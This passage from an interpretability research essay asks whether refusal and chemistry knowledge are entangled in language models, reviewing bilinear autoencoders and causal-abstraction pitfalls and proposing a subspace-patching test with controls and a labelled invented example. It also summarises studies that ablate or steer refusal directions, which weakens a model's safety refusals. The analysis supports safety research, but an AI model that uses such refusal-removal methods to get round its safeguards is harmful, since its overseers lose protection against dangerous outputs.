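For a unit circle represented by four latents, one for each direction along two axes, the ordinary penalty on the sum of activations averages 1.27 and falls if the SAE adds latents. The group penalty is 1 at every point, so it does not encourage the SAE to divide the circle further. This probably helps explain why dictionaries built from small groups did so much better than a TopK SAE in the test by Fel and colleagues. But they knew the shapes in advance. With refusal, the researcher has to choose the group size without knowing the shape, and a dictionary that can only learn groups of four will produce them whether or not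 refusal has four dimensions.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the latents themselves. Each latent has a symmetric matrix $W_i$ in place of a direction, and its activation is

$$z_i=x^{\top}W_i\,x.$$

This is a weighted sum of products between pairs of coordinates. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $xx^{\top}$, the table of all such products, instead of $x$.

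A latent of this kind can read codes that no single linear readout can. In the first sign-flip example, where harm appears as $+v$ in questions and $-v$ in stories, the matrix $W=vv^{\top}$ gives $(v\cdot x)^2$, which equals 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. In the second example, the activation is $x=sc+syv$, and the matrix $W=\tfrac12(cv^{\top}+vc^{\top})$ gives

$$x^{\top}Wx=(c\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=s\cdot sy=y,$$

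which is the harm label itself, because $s^2=1$. The price is that $x$ and $-x$ look identical. If a model simply represented harmful prompts as $+v$ and harmless ones as $-v$, no quadratic latent could distinguish them.

When a concept such as the days of the week lies on a circle in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, a single latent with $W=v_1v_1^{\top}+v_2v_2^{\top}$ has the same activation at every point on the circle. The latent shows that a day is present but not which day, so a researcher has to project the model's activation vector onto the plane to find the position.

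Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In the strictest, each matrix came from a single direction. In the middle version, each matrix combined a few directions from a shared list. In the loosest, it could take any form that the model's size allowed. Reconstruction error was lower the looser the version. Dooms and colleagues read this as evidence that language models contain many multidimensional structures. But each version can reproduce anything the stricter ones can, so we would expect this order on almost any data.

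The measured dimension also depended on the design. About five dimensions were enough to describe most latents in the middle version, but most used nearly all the available dimensions in the loosest. The earlier *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) found by inspection that most concepts looked linear. Neither result concerns refusal or harm. Dooms and colleagues also leave interventions to future work, so they haven't shown that the model uses the structures they found.

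Their comparison of different training runs is more useful for testing entanglement. When they changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces spanned by the whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar penalties. A claim about a subspace might therefore be more likely to hold after retraining than a claim about one latent. Two dictionaries with this much overall agreement could still differ on a rare concept, so a researcher would need to measure agreement for the harm or refusal subspace alone.

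### What a flexible map can find

Quadratic latents can read codes that linear ones miss, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using the most flexible method available. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher trains an invertible map from the network's activations to new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, such as "this request is harmful". The researcher then copies the values of these coordinates from one input to another and converts the result back into an activation. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

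Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, every network passes this test for every algorithm if the map can take any form. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

The proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies that input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would have computed for the input and store the result in the chosen coordinates. When the researcher changes those coordinates, the inverse map can return an activation that produces the required output, so the network can pass the test even though the map performs the algorithm's computation.

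Suppose one algorithm uses a single variable for chemistry and danger, another uses two separate variables, and both give the same answers as the model. If the conditions hold, the model passes the test for both algorithms. Without some limit on the map, the question of whether the model entangles chemistry and danger therefore has no answer.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model had to supply the right name to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm under test used one variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the test succeeded almost perfectly on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map succeeded almost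 perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

### Limits, new data and random models

One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise in the same way for these maps, whose success in the name task broadly followed the model's own progress. But this restriction assumes part of what we want to find out, because a linear map would miss a sign that changes with context or information stored in a vector's length.

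A researcher could set an intermediate limit that allows simple nonlinear codes without adding much room for overfitting. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, specifying a five-dimensional subspace takes about 20,000 numbers. A quadratic latent built from five directions takes about as many, whereas an unrestricted one takes about 8.4 million. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers working on probes faced the same choice between complexity and accuracy and never found a principled way to settle it, so any such limit is partly a matter of judgement.

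Testing on new data also helps, because the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting and say there is no guarantee that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. The new data should differ in kind from the training data, because their maps got near-perfect scores on random models even on unseen examples built in the same way as the training examples. For harm, the test could use another language, another task or a long conversation.

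A random-model control measures how much success comes from the method itself. The researcher fits the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and counts only the improvement over that result. For refusal, the model before safety training is a useful second control because it has the knowledge but rarely refuses. When Yeon and colleagues steered the base Llama model at every token, its refusal rate on harmful JailbreakBench requests rose from 2.6 to 73.1 per cent. Inducing refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model normally uses a direction to refuse, because their directions produced refusals in a model that hardly used them for that purpose.

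These controls matter for linear searches too. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal abstraction methods did better than chance on random models, and a search for a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can easily overfit a small set of prompts.

### An ordered test of entanglement

A test of entanglement can start from the model's activations and leave SAEs until later, so that a fault in the dictionary can't affect the main result. Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ perpendicular vectors of length one that span a candidate subspace. The researcher takes prompts in matched pairs, such as a harmful chemistry question and a harmless one with similar wording, and copies the contents of the subspace from prompt $B$ to prompt $A$:

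$$x_A'=x_A+UU^{\top}(x_B-x_A).$$

If the subspace carries what refusal depends on, copying its contents from the harmful prompt into the harmless one should make the model refuse an ordinary question. Running the test this way produces no harmful text. Because the copied contents come from a real prompt, the resulting activation is also less likely to lie far outside the model's normal range than a heavily steered one.

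Researchers should choose which subspace $U$ to test by its effect on behaviour. Let $R(U)$ be the change in the refusal rate when they intervene on $U$. To measure side effects, they copy the contents of $U$ between randomly chosen harmless questions and record the loss of accuracy, $C(U)$. The copied contents come from harmless questions, so fewer of the errors should be refusals. Researchers can exclude the remaining refusals by comparing accuracy only on questions that the model attempts both with and without the intervention.

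The search should try to keep $C(U)$ low, because a high value means little if nobody looked for a subspace with a lower value. The final measurement has to use questions and subjects that the search did not use.

Next comes the number of dimensions. For a required change in refusal $\rho$, the quantity of interest is

$$C_k^*(\rho)=\min_{\dim U=k,\;R(U)\ge\rho}C(U),$$

the lowest cost of achieving that change with $k$ dimensions. Comparing costs at the same $\rho$ prevents a weak intervention from looking clean merely because it does little. The lowest cost shouldn't rise noticeably as $k$ grows, since a researcher can always add a dimension that the activations barely use. If the measured cost does rise, the search has probably missed a better subspace.

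Changing any part of an activation can do some damage, so random subspaces with the same number of dimensions provide a baseline. Size alone isn't a fair match. A random five-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average only about 0.12 per cent of the variance, while one selected for its effects may contain several per cent. The random subspaces should therefore also match the share of variance

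$$v(U)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^{\top}\Sigma U)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. One way to achieve this is to draw them from the directions in which activations vary most.

The researcher also has to test the reverse by selecting a second subspace for its effect on chemistry answers, changing its contents, and measuring refusal of dangerous chemistry requests and of other dangerous requests. If only the chemistry refusals change, the model probably needs its knowledge of chemistry to recognise the danger, even if refusal can be removed without removing that knowledge. Measuring the angle between the two subspaces isn't enough, because even perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers.

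All of these tests need repeating across contexts. A subspace selected on English questions should also be tested on other languages, tasks and reasons for refusal, and on long conversations. Averaging the results over all contexts could hide that a subspace works in one context and has the opposite effect in another.

Only then do SAEs enter the test. The researcher forms groups of latents, for example from their Ising couplings, and compares the subspace $V$ that a group spans with $U$. If both have $k$ dimensions and $V$ has perpendicular columns of length one, their overlap is

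$$o(U,V)=\frac1k\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones in a $d$-dimensional space. Groups from SAEs trained with different random seeds should span similar subspaces even if their latents don't match. The comparison should also cover several L0 values, after the check on decoder similarity has ruled out those that are clearly too low.

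The reconstruction error needs its own measurement inside the subspace,

$$\eta(U)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^{\top}(x-\hat x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^{\top}(x-\mu)\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. An SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance overall could miss a subspace containing 2 per cent of it completely. To find out whether the missing part matters, the researcher copies only the error's contribution to the subspace from one prompt to another. If refusal changes, the latents have left out something that the model uses.

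### Which conclusions the results permit

The table assumes that the researcher has repeated each measurement often enough to rule out chance.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Refusal changes, and the cost is no higher than for matched random subspaces | Refusal can change without affecting the capability tested |
| The cost is high with one dimension but falls to the random level with more | The mixing came from using a single direction |
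| The cost stays above the random level at every dimension and in every context | Evidence of model entanglement, as far as linear subspaces can show it |
| Linear subspaces have a high cost, but a restricted nonlinear map has a low one, works in new contexts and fails on a random model | The two are separable, but not by a linear subspace |
| The selected subspace changes refusal no more than random ones do | No conclusion about refusal |
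| Changing the capability subspace alters refusal, but not the reverse | Refusal depends on the capability in one direction only |
| Latents mix safety and capability, but a subspace of the activations separates them | Apparent entanglement from the dictionary |
| The mixing depends on the SAE's seed or L0 | No conclusion about the model from those latents |
| Groups of latents look separate, but copying the error changes both refusal and capability | The SAE may have hidden a connection |

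The third row is not proof, because another search might find a better subspace. It is more convincing if different search methods reach the same minimum and also find a clean subspace in a test model where the researcher has built in two separate features.

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of chemistry questions correctly, and a researcher requires every intervention to change the refusal rate by 60 percentage points.

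| Invented intervention | Chemistry accuracy lost (points) | Lost with matched random subspaces (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE latent | 9 | 1 |
| Best single direction | 6 | 1 |
| Best three-dimensional subspace | 1 | 1 |
| Best five-dimensional subspace | 1 | 1 |

The three-dimensional subspace changes refusal just as much as the latent does and lowers the score no more than a random subspace does, so the other 8 points lost with the latent reflect the latent's own mixed content. Someone who tested only the latent would wrongly conclude that refusal and chemistry are entangled. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 70 per cent is about 1.4 points, so the 5-point improvement over the single direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

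If the larger subspaces had also produced a 6-point loss, the experiment would have supported model entanglement. If changing the chemistry subspace reduced refusals of dangerous chemistry requests by 30 points but refusals of other dangerous requests by only 2, the model would need its knowledge of chemistry to recognise chemical danger. Its refusals could still change without any loss of that knowledge.

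### How close existing studies come

None of the studies discussed here carries out the whole sequence. Winninger's experiment on Qwen 3 8B comes closest to a subspace-level test of overlap. Ablating more directions weakened refusal further while the general knowledge score stayed stable, which suggests separability. However, the random directions weren't matched for variance, and the average score could stay stable despite a loss in one subject, such as chemistry.

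Wollschläger and colleagues chose directions by their effects and showed that a better choice reduces side effects. They compared benchmark results only for single directions, so their comparisons don't show how side effects change with the dimension of a cone. Yeon and colleagues changed many directions at once and measured three capabilities, but they didn't test random banks of the same size or count the dimensions involved.

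All three changed refusal and then looked for damage to capability. None did the opposite, which would be to change what a model knows about a dangerous subject and test whether it still recognises dangerous requests. Recognition seems more likely to depend on knowledge than capability is to depend on refusal, since a model can hardly judge a request to be dangerous without some understanding of its content.
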